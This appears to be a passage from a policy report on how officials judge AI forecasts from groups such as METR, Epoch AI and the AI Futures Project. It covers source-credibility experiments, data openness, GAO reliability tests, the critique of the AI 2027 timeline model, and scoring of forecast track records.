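In the survey, a neutral source persuaded people as well as a friendly one did. In the field trial, a neutral source seemed to produce only a little over half as much action as a friendly one, though the sample was too small to be sure of the difference. Politicians who believe both sources equally may still be more likely to act on an ally's advice, because it is easier to defend to their own party.

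The Canadian and Spanish results are consistent, given the readers' different jobs. The career analysts in Doberstein's study marked down think tanks of both the left and the right, while elected politicians in Spain were open to think tanks on their own side. A source that wants to reach both kinds of reader loses little by staying neutral. If half the towns share a partisan sender's politics and half do not, the sender's average gain in Spain is about one percentage point (1.7 from towns on its own side and 0.3 from the others), compared with 0.9 for the LSE professor. Two partisan senders who each write only to their own side would do better, but few forecasting groups have a trusted counterpart in the other party.

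### Whether officials want research at all

The source of a study can influence officials only if they pay attention to research, and the best evidence that they do comes from Brazil. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments run with the national confederation of municipalities. In one, 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, guessed how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their town. They also received lottery tickets for a trip to the United States and could give some up to learn what a real study had found. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36.

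The officials offered more for studies with large samples. Among those who said in a follow-up survey that they preferred the larger studies, 59% gave statistical precision as a reason. The officials did not offer more for studies from countries closer to Brazil's income level. After seeing a result, they moved their estimates towards it, and further when the sample was large, though about a quarter did not change their estimates at all. By the researchers' rough calculation, the officials responded to sample size in the right direction, but less than the learning model above would recommend. Experienced politicians can evidently use a sign of quality that doesn't depend on who the author is.

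The other experiment tested whether officials act on research. Hjort and colleagues invited a random selection of mayors at a convention to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers, which earlier trials had found to increase payment. Just under 38% of those invited came. When the researchers checked 15 to 24 months later, attending had raised the chance that a town sent such letters by 10 percentage points, from a base of 32%. The mayors heard the findings from a confederation they belonged to and from researchers at well-known universities. Hjort and colleagues note that they did not test how mayors would have received the same findings from a local think tank or the press, so their results show the effect of research when officials already trust the people presenting it.

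A prestigious name attracts officials in some countries but not in others. Guedes-Neto, in *Bureaucratic Interest in Academic Evidence*, reports a field experiment that invited nearly 9,000 national officials in Peru, India and Tanzania to training on a website of results from randomised trials. Some invitations came from American researchers and others from similar local ones. The American name drew significantly more interest in Peru, but not in India or Tanzania. Some officials also read that colleagues in their ministry had already shown interest, which usually encourages people to join in but here reduced their interest. Guedes-Neto suggests that officials may treat knowledge as something a colleague can share with them later, or as an advantage that loses its value once others have it. If that is right, a forecasting group gains little by telling one ministry team that another already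 uses its data.

Officials can also discount evidence that conflicts with their views. The Living Library's *The Role of Evidence in Politics* describes an experiment in which politicians interpreted information to fit their existing attitudes. The researchers had expected more evidence to weaken this tendency, but it made the tendency stronger. The Brazilian officials showed little sign of this bias, although the estimates were imprecise. This may be because the mayors had no strong commitment for or against the children's programme. If politicians have already taken a public position on AI, more evidence may harden their views.

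In *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, Briscese and List (2026) plan to test whether officials who resist a finding doubt the study or just dislike the answer. In an earlier survey, Briscese and List showed policymakers that a popular savings incentive did not work. The policymakers lowered their opinion of the incentive but also became less keen on further experiments. The new experiment will present another disappointing result to between 100 and 300 officials and contractors who run state savings programmes in the US. One group will see only the result, and a second will also read a short note on why the study is reliable, covering its randomised design, its sample size and the journal that published it. If the note softens the reaction, the officials had been doubting the study. If it makes no difference, better documentation is unlikely to win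 over people who dislike a result. The answer matters to forecasting groups that spend heavily on explaining their methods.

### Experiments with officials on AI

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which officials judge the same AI forecast attributed to different sources. The closest study varied the content of emails instead. Late in 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed about 7,300 US state legislators in partnership with an AI think tank, which *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes as leading and non-partisan. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a faulty facial-recognition match. Others gave expert information with a fact sheet, and a control version only described the think tank. The emails also varied in whether they stressed economic competition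 or ethics. The researchers recorded who clicked on the links and who registered for or attended a webinar.

The journal article *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* reports that expert information raised legislators' engagement by 28% over the control and stories raised it by 34%, and treats the two as equally effective. Legislators responded to ethics as readily as to economics, regardless of party. They were more likely to engage if their state had not yet legislated on AI, or if their legislature had more staff and longer sessions.

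Every message came from the think tank, so the experiment can't show whether the source matters. Clicks also measure interest, and a legislator may click on something without believing it. Still, the result helps explain why a scenario such as *AI 2027* can spread at least as widely in a legislature as a careful dataset. If legislators are as willing to open a story as a fact sheet, their attention is a poor guide to which of the two is better founded. The control email's poor performance also suggests that a group gets little attention by only introducing itself.

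Other experiments have addressed related questions. Schiff's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a 2025 conference paper on an experiment in South Korea's National Assembly, which studied how legislators want AI to be governed rather than whose evidence they believe. In *More than Mere Access*, Furnas, LaPira and colleagues (2023) surveyed 436 congressional staffers and varied who was making a request, what the request was and what evidence supported it. The study was about moneyed interests, but its design would suit AI forecasts well. A researcher could show staffers one extrapolation of METR's time horizons under the name of METR, a university, an AI company or a federal agency, with or without a link to the data, and ask whether they would pass it on to their member of Congress.

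### From think tanks to forecasting groups

Until somebody runs such an experiment, the evidence on think tanks is the best substitute. Career analysts will probably find the same text less credible from a forecasting group than from a university. The gap should be smaller for a group with no visible political side, so Epoch AI, which makes no policy recommendations, should fare better than the AI Futures Project, which does. But the Canadian analysts reacted to the ideology they perceived, so an official who has heard colleagues attack effective altruism may treat any group with ties to the movement as partisan, whether or not it makes policy recommendations.

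Unlike most think tanks, these groups publish data that readers can check. Doberstein's Canadian analysts saw only excerpts, so they had little to judge by except the argument and the source's name. An analyst who opens METR's results and recalculates a time horizon needs the name much less, and the Brazilian experiment suggests that officials respond to signs of quality when they see them. But few readers check the data. A minister reading a one-page summary or a senator hearing five minutes of testimony has little more to go on than Doberstein's analysts did.

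The name attached to a finding can also change before it reaches an official. A minister who finds METR's chart in the International AI Safety Report may trust it as they would a report that governments commissioned, although the measurements behind the chart are no more accurate. This is in effect the swap Doberstein made in his experiment.

These results are harder to apply to organisations that officials don't know. The Fraser Institute and FAES are prominent in their own countries, and the Spanish emails also described each think tank in a way that made its politics plain. Many officials will never have heard of METR or Epoch AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that most local US officials surveyed in 2022 and 2023 felt inadequately informed about AI. Most also have no training in forecasting. People who can't judge the content may rely more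 on the sender's name, but that doesn't help if they don't recognise it. They might then treat the group as neutral, or pass over it for a university they recognise. Neither the Canadian nor the Spanish experiment included an obscure sender, so they don't show which is more likely.

The subject of the research matters too. The minimum wage has divided left and right for decades, and Canadian analysts could guess in advance what each think tank would conclude. Left and right had no such settled positions on AI when US states began to legislate on it. *How new issues become polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) drew on a survey of 129 state legislators and on debates in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. It found that early lawmaking often involved compromise, partly because legislators deferred to nonpartisan experts. Where legislators still do, a forecasting group could be in the same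 position as the LSE professor in Spain. The division that matters may also be unrelated to party. An official who thinks catastrophic risk from AI is far-fetched could treat a worried forecaster as an opponent even if they vote the same way, and no experiment has tested that kind of mismatch.

The effect sizes do not transfer either. García-Hombrados and colleagues chose the Wikipedia advice because it was cheap, effective, politically neutral and within a mayor's power, so that the main remaining variable would be the sender's ideology. Forecasts about AI usually come with harder requests. For example, Kokotajlo's advice to senators on computing power was expensive and contested, and it rested on a forecast that nobody could yet check.

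## Open data and methods

Officials can check a forecast without a referee's report if the group behind it has published enough of its data and methods. Trump's Gold Standard Science order calls for transparency, but groups can differ widely in how much they disclose.

### Degrees of openness

The least a group can publish is a figure. For example, Epoch AI's *AI energy use* includes a finding from September 2026 that the record for power capacity in a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. A reader can work out from that sentence alone that the record grows by a factor of about 2.3 a year, but not which data centres set it or how Epoch AI estimated their power.

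Readers can answer some of those questions with published data. They can look up an entry they know something about and see whether the trend depends on a handful of points. Published code shows how the group got from the data to the figure, including any steps that the written explanation omits or gets wrong. Data and code only make a check possible, so openness is greatest when an outsider has reproduced the result.

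Some reproductions test more than others. An outsider who reruns a group's code on the group's data will catch mistakes and undocumented steps, but will repeat any bad assumption. Fithian applied a different statistical model to METR's results, so he could also see how much the time horizons depended on METR's method.

Groups can release code without much data. The AI Futures Project did so with its timeline model, because many of the inputs were its forecasters' own judgments.

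| Release | What the group publishes | What outsiders cannot see | What outsiders can redo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's training compute estimates | A downloadable dataset with sources, notes and confidence ratings | The true figures, when developers don't disclose them | Any estimate, with different assumptions |
| METR's time horizons | Horizons, results of individual runs and analysis code | Most of the tasks | The statistics, as Fithian did |
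| METR's assessment of Anthropic | Main conclusions, marked where they rest on redacted material | The evidence Anthropic redacted | Very little |
| The AI Futures Project's 2025 timeline model | Code and parameter values | How the forecasters reached their final, adjusted dates | The simulation, as several people did |
| The *AI 2027* story | The text and some supporting research | Probabilities for most of the steps | Nothing, for most of the plot |

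METR keeps most of its tasks private because AI companies train their models on text from the public web. A model that had seen the tasks and their solutions could do well from memory, which would inflate its time horizon. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes the same problem in *Artificial Intelligence*, its 2024 report on how companies develop generative AI. Outsiders can recompute a horizon, but because most of the tasks are private, they can't check whether those tasks have clear instructions and fair scoring. An agency that needed to know could ask METR to show it the tasks in confidence.

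### GAO's test of outside data

GAO's *Assessing Data Reliability* (2019) explains how the office's auditors decide whether to use someone else's numbers. Data are reliable if they measure what the auditors are studying and are complete and accurate enough for that purpose. The guide covers data from private organisations and treats estimates and projections as data. Auditors must assess the data even if they name the source.

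Auditors must assess data that materially support a finding, conclusion or recommendation. One test is whether the evidence would still be sufficient without the data. Auditors usually don't have to assess background figures, so they can quote the Census Bureau's estimate of the US population for context without testing it. But they do have to assess a background figure if it is the reason for the audit or is likely to attract heavy scrutiny. They would probably have to assess METR's doubling time, for example, if a report opened with it to explain why Congress should look into AI agents.

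How much work GAO does to check data depends on how important the data are to the report, whether independent evidence supports them, and how much harm an error could do. GAO considers the risk greater when the data may shape legislation, when people are likely to quote them widely, or when the subject is controversial. Most AI forecasts that reach Congress meet all three conditions.

Auditors usually start by interviewing the people who run the database, reading its documentation and running simple tests for missing values, duplicates and impossible dates. If doubts remain, they can trace a random sample of records back to their source documents to estimate the error rate. They can also trace documents to the database to find missing records. An auditor could do both with Epoch AI's data by checking the sources for 50 models and then looking for recently announced models that the dataset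 lacks. When a developer has disclosed nothing, the source may be a news report about how many chips it bought, and tracing would confirm only that Epoch AI had used the report correctly.

The auditors conclude that the data are sufficiently reliable, not sufficiently reliable, or of undetermined reliability. This verdict applies to one use of the data, not to the whole database. Data with errors can still pass if a reasonable person who knew about the errors would not doubt the finding. Auditors can also report a number less precisely, such as "about 100,000", so that it is no more precise than the data support.

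"Undetermined" means that the auditors could not learn enough to decide. GAO warns that this is especially likely with data from private organisations, because GAO may have no authority to ask them for more information. Auditors can still use undetermined data if their managers agree on a compelling reason and the report makes the limitations clear. Acceptable reasons include support from credible independent evidence and wide use by outside experts or policymakers. Wide use is a weak reason for AI forecasts, because many of the experts and policymakers may be quoting the same chart.

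GAO does not appear to have published an assessment of any forecasting group's data. Its 2024 report on generative AI drew mainly on documents and interviews from eight companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. GAO did not evaluate how well the companies' safety practices worked, and it could not judge how they selected their training data because they would not share the details. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which covers the environmental and human effects of generative AI, found that estimates varied widely because data were lacking.

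However, GAO has repeated a forecast without testing it. *AI Agents* (2025), a two-page GAO briefing for legislators, reports that agents may make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions by 2028. It attributes the forecast to "one organization" and gives no method. The figure matches a prediction by Gartner, a commercial research firm. The briefing includes a note that it is "not an audit product", which may be why it does not assess the forecast's reliability. A legislator who wanted to check the 15% would first have to find out who made the forecast, whereas METR's chart is labeled with METR's name.

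Forecasting groups' data can also reach federal analysts through another organisation's index. In May 2026 GAO published a framework for comparing countries' competitiveness in AI. Citing the 2019 guide, GAO tells analysts to check whether data are available, reliable and comparable. It suggests the number of notable machine-learning models as one indicator, taken from Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool. Stanford's counts of notable models come from Epoch AI, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists Epoch AI among its data sources. An analyst who accepted the count because it came from Stanford would not have assessed Epoch AI, which produced it.

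If GAO applied its test to the groups, it would probably reach different verdicts on different claims from the same group. METR's run-level results could well be reliable enough to support a finding that AI agents complete much longer software tasks than they did two years ago. They would be a poor basis for a finding about office jobs, because they measure software tasks. GAO would probably rate METR's assessment of Anthropic as undetermined, because it would not have the redacted evidence.

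### Checking whether a disputed assumption matters

Critics of an estimate often dispute one of its assumptions. If the research group has published its inputs, an official can check whether changing that assumption would change the estimate.

Suppose that Epoch AI has to estimate the training compute of a new model whose developer has disclosed nothing. The standard calculation is:

training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

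Utilisation is the average speed of the chips during training as a share of their top speed. It is below 100% because the chips spend part of the time waiting for data and for one another. Outsiders can sometimes estimate the number of chips from purchases or satellite images, but they can rarely observe utilisation, so this input is easy to dispute.

Suppose the developer used 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. At full speed they would perform 7.8 × 10^25 operations. At 35% utilisation the estimate is about 2.7 × 10^25. A critic who thinks 50% is more realistic would get about 3.9 × 10^25, which is 43% higher. Both estimates are above the EU AI Act's 10^25 threshold for presuming systemic risk. The developer could still argue that its model poses no such risk, but disputing the utilisation figure would help only if it could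 show that the true figure was below 13%. Other errors would also have to be large to bring the estimate below the threshold. With half as many chips, the estimate at 35% utilisation is still 1.4 × 10^25.

The same dispute can change the legal result for a smaller model. With 3,000 chips, 35% utilisation gives about 0.8 × 10^25 operations and 50% gives about 1.2 × 10^25. In that case a regulator would need better evidence before acting, and might ask the developer for its records.

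This is a simple case of what GAO calls sensitivity analysis, which means changing one decision at a time to see which could alter the conclusion. It requires the inputs, because an official who had only the final figure of 2.7 × 10^25 and heard that the utilisation assumption was wrong could not tell whether the error mattered. Whether it matters also depends on how the estimate is used. An estimate good enough to place a model above the EU threshold might be useless for ranking two developers whose totals differ by 30%.

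### The timeline model behind *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project published supporting research with *AI 2027*, including a simulation of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, which it defined as an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a human. The code was public and only about 300 lines long, and titotal, a computational physicist working in spare time, went through it line by line in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The critic had been content to ignore the scenario and wait for its predictions to fail until it kept spreading.

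One of the model's two methods extended METR's trend. It started in 2025 with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes that doubled every 4.5 months, and calculated when the horizon would be long enough for a superhuman coder. Two of the forecasters disagreed about the horizon needed, with Eli Lifland putting it at ten years and Nikola Jurkovic at a month and a half. The model then added a few months for the AI to become cheap, and shortened the whole period to account for AI speeding up AI research.

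The forecasters gave roughly 40% probability to ordinary exponential growth and about the same to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. titotal turned this description into an equation. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.6, and so on, so n doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1 months.

As n grows, the total approaches 45 months but never exceeds it. The curve therefore includes infinitely many doublings before month 45, when the time horizon becomes infinite whatever its starting length. For the same reason, the forecasters' disagreement about the threshold has little effect on the date. If a working year is 2,000 hours, Lifland's threshold is about 80 times Jurkovic's. That difference adds more than two years under ordinary exponential growth but less than eight months on the superexponential curve.

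A Reddit user, mambo-12345, demonstrated the problem by running the code with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. An AI that could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks should be very far from replacing a researcher, but the simulation still gave a median date of 2035 and a most likely date in mid-2026.

titotal accepted that a curve can be useful for a few years even if it breaks down later, but saw no good evidence for this one. The forecasters had fixed the 10% without explaining it and had not allowed for any uncertainty in it, although it was one of the most influential numbers in the model. One of their arguments for faster growth pointed the wrong way. They had noted that companies now release models sooner after training than they used to. But if that is true, part of the recent speed-up in public models comes from shorter delays, and the underlying progress is slower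 than it looks. The written explanation contained almost no equations and in places misdescribed the code.

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They withdrew the argument about release delays and admitted that a graph they had circulated did not closely represent a typical run of the model. They promised to explain more clearly that the "exponential" version also sped up once AI began to help with research, and that the forecasters had adjusted some estimates by judgment after fitting a curve to the data. They paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes.

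They did not concede the main point. Lifland still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. He defended faster-than-exponential growth, arguing, for example, that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. He said forecasters have to include important factors even when they lack data on them, and he called the model the "least bad" available. But he agreed that setting so many parameters by judgment was a reason to distrust the forecasts.

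Lifland had already revised the model by 8 June 2025, eleven days before the critique came out, and later apologised for not announcing the change. The new version allowed for uncertainty in the 10% figure. Its median dates were 2029 and 2030, with a 25–40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. titotal thought the revision dealt with some of the objections but not most. In December 2025 the group released a new model, which readers can run on a website with their own parameters. At release, its forecast for the full automation of coding was a few years later than the April 2025 model's, mainly because the group assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. titotal had also criticised how the old model handled those speed-ups, but this does not show that the critique caused the change.

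Because of these revisions, a briefing that cites "the AI 2027 model" could refer to any of several versions whose forecasts differ by years. The briefing needs to give the version and its date.

### Trust and ammunition

Publishing the code let titotal show that a starting horizon of nanoseconds made so little difference. Without it, titotal could only have called the scenario implausible. Publishing it also won the forecasters some credit from their critics, and titotal described them as open to criticism and helpful. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, a response by a third party, praised the substance of the critique but argued that in several places it demanded too close a fit to past data. All of these people know the subject and read the details. Nobody has measured how the episode affected the group's standing among officials, who are more likely to have seen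 the headline with the word "bad" in it.

The supporting material for *AI 2027* had probably earned trust before anyone checked it. titotal suspected that the scenario spread widely because it combined a gripping story with research that looked rigorous. Lifland acknowledged that Scott Alexander, who helped write it, and others had sometimes cited the research's length as a reason to take it seriously. Lifland considered adding a prominent warning that the forecast relied on judgment, but hesitated because readers outside his circle might conclude that it was useless. The warning would have helped officials, who are among those readers.

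Publishing the code also does not ensure that someone will find its faults. *The practical value of flawed models* describes another outsider who had run the simulation earlier and set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero because it looked suspicious, but who had not noticed how strange the curve was.

Openness can also make a group look worse than a secretive rival. The AI Futures Project's model has a long list of known faults, while the forecast that agents will make 15% of work decisions has none, because legislators received it without a method that anyone could criticise. It makes more sense for an official to ask whether each fault changes the number they want to use, and whether the group has corrected it, than to count published criticisms, which would favour the 15% forecast. Removing the argument about release delays changed the case for the AI Futures Project's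 forecast but not the arithmetic. The assumption of superexponential growth matters much more. Lifland calculated that somebody who ruled it out, but accepted the rest of the updated model, would still give superhuman coders more than a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. That could be enough to justify a contingency plan, but a minister could not responsibly announce 2027 as the expected date.

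### What openness cannot do for a scenario

The simulation estimated the date of one event. *AI 2027* goes on to describe what companies and governments do afterwards, and no code or dataset could generate most of that description. titotal's critique, nearly as long as the write-up it criticised, covered only the timelines forecast, the first step in the argument. Even if that forecast had been entirely correct, the rest of the story would still have depended on judgments about politics and human behaviour.

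An outsider who reproduces even the simulated part learns only that the assumptions lead to the dates. In the Aqua Book's terms, public code lets officials verify the model but not validate it, because whether the model suits the question depends on how AI will develop. Past data don't settle how AI will develop, because titotal could draw several curves that all fitted METR's measurements and then diverged.

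The AI Futures Project published three sets of forecasts made with the same model. Jurkovic's median date was 2027, Lifland's was 2028, and the median from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, was 2032. Anyone could rerun all three and get the same answers. The forecasts differed because the forecasters judged the inputs differently, and only later events could show whose judgments were better.

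## Track records

Officials can now compare some of the forecasts that these groups and others published between 2022 and 2025 with what happened. This practice owes a lot to Philip Tetlock. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that in the 1980s Tetlock noticed highly respected analysts disagreeing fundamentally about how the cold war was going, and wondered what the word "expert" could then mean. He later collected experts' predictions as probabilities and checked them against events years afterward.

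### What makes a forecast scorable

To be scored, a forecast needs a date, a probability and a rule for deciding the outcome. "AI will soon transform programming" has none of these. A version that could be scored is "METR will report an 80% time horizon of at least 40 hours by 31 December 2027", with a probability of, for example, 60%.

The rule for settling a forecast causes most of the trouble, because the measure it relies on can disappear before the date arrives. One survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for AI persuasion during 2025, but the company dropped the category that April, so the question was never resolved. In 2019, Coefficient Giving commissioned forecasts of AI progress from the platform Metaculus. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that 69 of the 111 questions had resolved unambiguously by June 2023, though some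 of the others still had years to run.

Broad ideas such as artificial general intelligence also need a definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel defines it as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Because the panel's own later opinion decides the outcome, the results are easy to misreport. Comments under the institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that it first mishandled the results of another question decided this way. It corrected the report after readers objected, and titotal published an explanation of the error.

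Even an honest tally of hits and misses means little if the predictions came without probabilities. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions and found 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. A 48% hit rate would be poor if the authors had been 90% sure of each prediction and impressive if they had thought each one unlikely.

### The Brier score

The Brier score measures the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a group forecasts five events and four of them happen. A forecaster who said 80% each time has a gap of 0.2 on four events and 0.8 on the fifth:

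(4 × 0.2² + 0.8²) / 5 = (0.16 + 0.64) / 5 = 0.16

A forecaster who said 30% each time has a gap of 0.7 on four events and 0.3 on the fifth:

(4 × 0.7² + 0.3²) / 5 = (1.96 + 0.09) / 5 = 0.41

Lower is better, and anyone can score 0.25 by always saying 50%. The second forecaster therefore did worse than somebody who knew nothing.

If the five events are unrelated, this is fairly strong evidence. The first forecaster gave the exact pattern of results a probability of 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or about 8%, and the second gave it 0.3⁴ × 0.7, or about 0.6%. The pattern was therefore about 14 times as likely under the first forecaster's probabilities.

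Now suppose that all five events depend on whether AI progress is fast. The two forecasters agree about what would follow from fast progress and disagree only about its likelihood, which one puts at roughly 80% and the other at roughly 30%. Progress turns out to be fast, and most of the events follow. The Brier scores are the same as before, but the record is now closer to one test than to five, so it favours the first forecaster by only about 80 to 30, or less than 3 to 1.

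Epoch AI notes that AI models' scores on mathematics and computer-use benchmarks rise and fall quite closely with their scores on coding, perhaps because one general capability drives them all. A forecaster who was right about five benchmarks in 2025 may therefore have made only one good guess.

Small gaps between forecasters also take many questions to confirm. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots by an average of 0.26 points a question. The p-value was 0.935, so if the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance more than nine times in ten. The Forecasting Research Institute's leaderboard for AI forecasters includes a model only after about 50 days of predictions, the time its analysis found necessary for a reliable estimate (*How well can large language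 models predict the future?*, 2025). A group that publishes a handful of dated claims a year will take a long time to build a comparable record.

### Forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, ran the survey and recruited mostly through its newsletter and X. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. The AI Futures Project helped Epoch AI write the review, and officials may want to judge the credibility of both groups.

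| Question | Value at the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
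| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The median forecast was nearly exact on two benchmarks, too low on two and somewhat high on one. It underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the survey's starting figure relied on an OpenAI number from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, but even a forecaster who started from that figure and expected revenue to triple would have predicted only $19.2 billion.

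The respondents also put probabilities on whether OpenAI would raise its other risk ratings. The median was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised all three. Those medians have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than always saying 50%, although three questions are too few to prove much. Because OpenAI sets the ratings itself, respondents had to predict the company's decisions as well as its technology, and some thought it would be reluctant to report a higher risk.

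Many respondents gave an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. These ranges contained the outcome 87% of the time on RE-Bench and SWE-bench but only 58% of the time on revenue, where respondents were much too confident.

A year of benchmark results does little to settle whether human-level machines will arrive by 2030. Epoch AI split the respondents into those who expected such machines by then and those who expected them later. The second group predicted the benchmark scores slightly better, but the difference was well within chance (p = 0.39). People can also agree about next year's scores and disagree about what the scores mean for the wider economy.

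### Superforecasters, experts and company leaders

The longest test so far began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They made short-, medium- and long-run forecasts about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved.

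Superforecasters and domain experts both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the results AI models achieved on three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, while domain experts had assigned 24.6%. The largest surprise was the gold-medal performance at the Olympiad in July 2025, to which superforecasters had assigned 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

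Yet over all 38 questions, superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. Superforecasters did better on some green technologies, where progress was slower than expected. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters tend to expect less change than specialists do, which helped them on hydrogen and hurt them on AI. An official who picked forecasters by overall score would miss this difference between topics.

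Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of many forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not clearly beat the trend rule. Before paying for a group's forecast, an official should ask how much more accurate the group's past forecasts were than the trend rule.

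Forecasts from the institute's later Longitudinal Expert AI Panel have also been low. Panellists surveyed between 20 April and 11 May 2026 predicted the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. The panel's forecasts for the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro were low too, though panellists disagreed considerably. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% on the benchmark's hard problems by 2030.

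In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the panel, compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months.

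Todd also scored his own forecasts. He had predicted that models would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts, but they reached 94% in September. He explains that it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. Extending the new trend would have been more accurate. Like most forecasters, he correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

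The wording of a question can greatly affect a forecaster's score, as forecasts about mathematics show. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize, until about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds, the panel's 60% scores 0.16 and Todd's 7% scores 0.86, where lower is better, but Todd answered a much harder question. The panel's score also would not reflect that the event came 14 years before the deadline, so officials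 should prefer questions that ask for probabilities at several dates.

Todd's favorable verdict on company leaders also depends on how he treats lateness. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), on the website AI Forecast Ledger, counts a forecast as a miss if it hasn't come true by its date. By September 2026, only one of its five settled forecasts had come true. The misses included predictions that AI would write 90% of code and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. A prediction that comes true a year late fails this test but nearly passes Todd's. The website also collects the "loudest" predictions, which are hardly a fair sample. For a minister planning over a decade, a one-year delay is a small error, but a regulator with a deadline next spring may need the stricter test.

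### When forecasters grade themselves

The AI Futures Project has graded *AI 2027* against events. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated a "pace of progress" for each number in the scenario. If the scenario predicted that AI would reach a level in 12 months and it took 16, the pace would be 75%. In February 2026 they put overall progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, and a note in July raised the figure to about 75%.

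The result depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo first averaged within categories to keep it from dominating, and got between 58% and 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. To their credit, they chose the less flattering method and published both results, but the choice would have been more convincing if they had made it before the results came in.

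The individual results are more useful than the average. SWE-bench scores rose from 72% to 74.5% by the middle of 2025, while the scenario predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the group's model, but at 66% of the pace on the graph the group first circulated, which contained an error. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded most of the scenario's descriptive passages as on pace, but acknowledged that one was already true when they published it.

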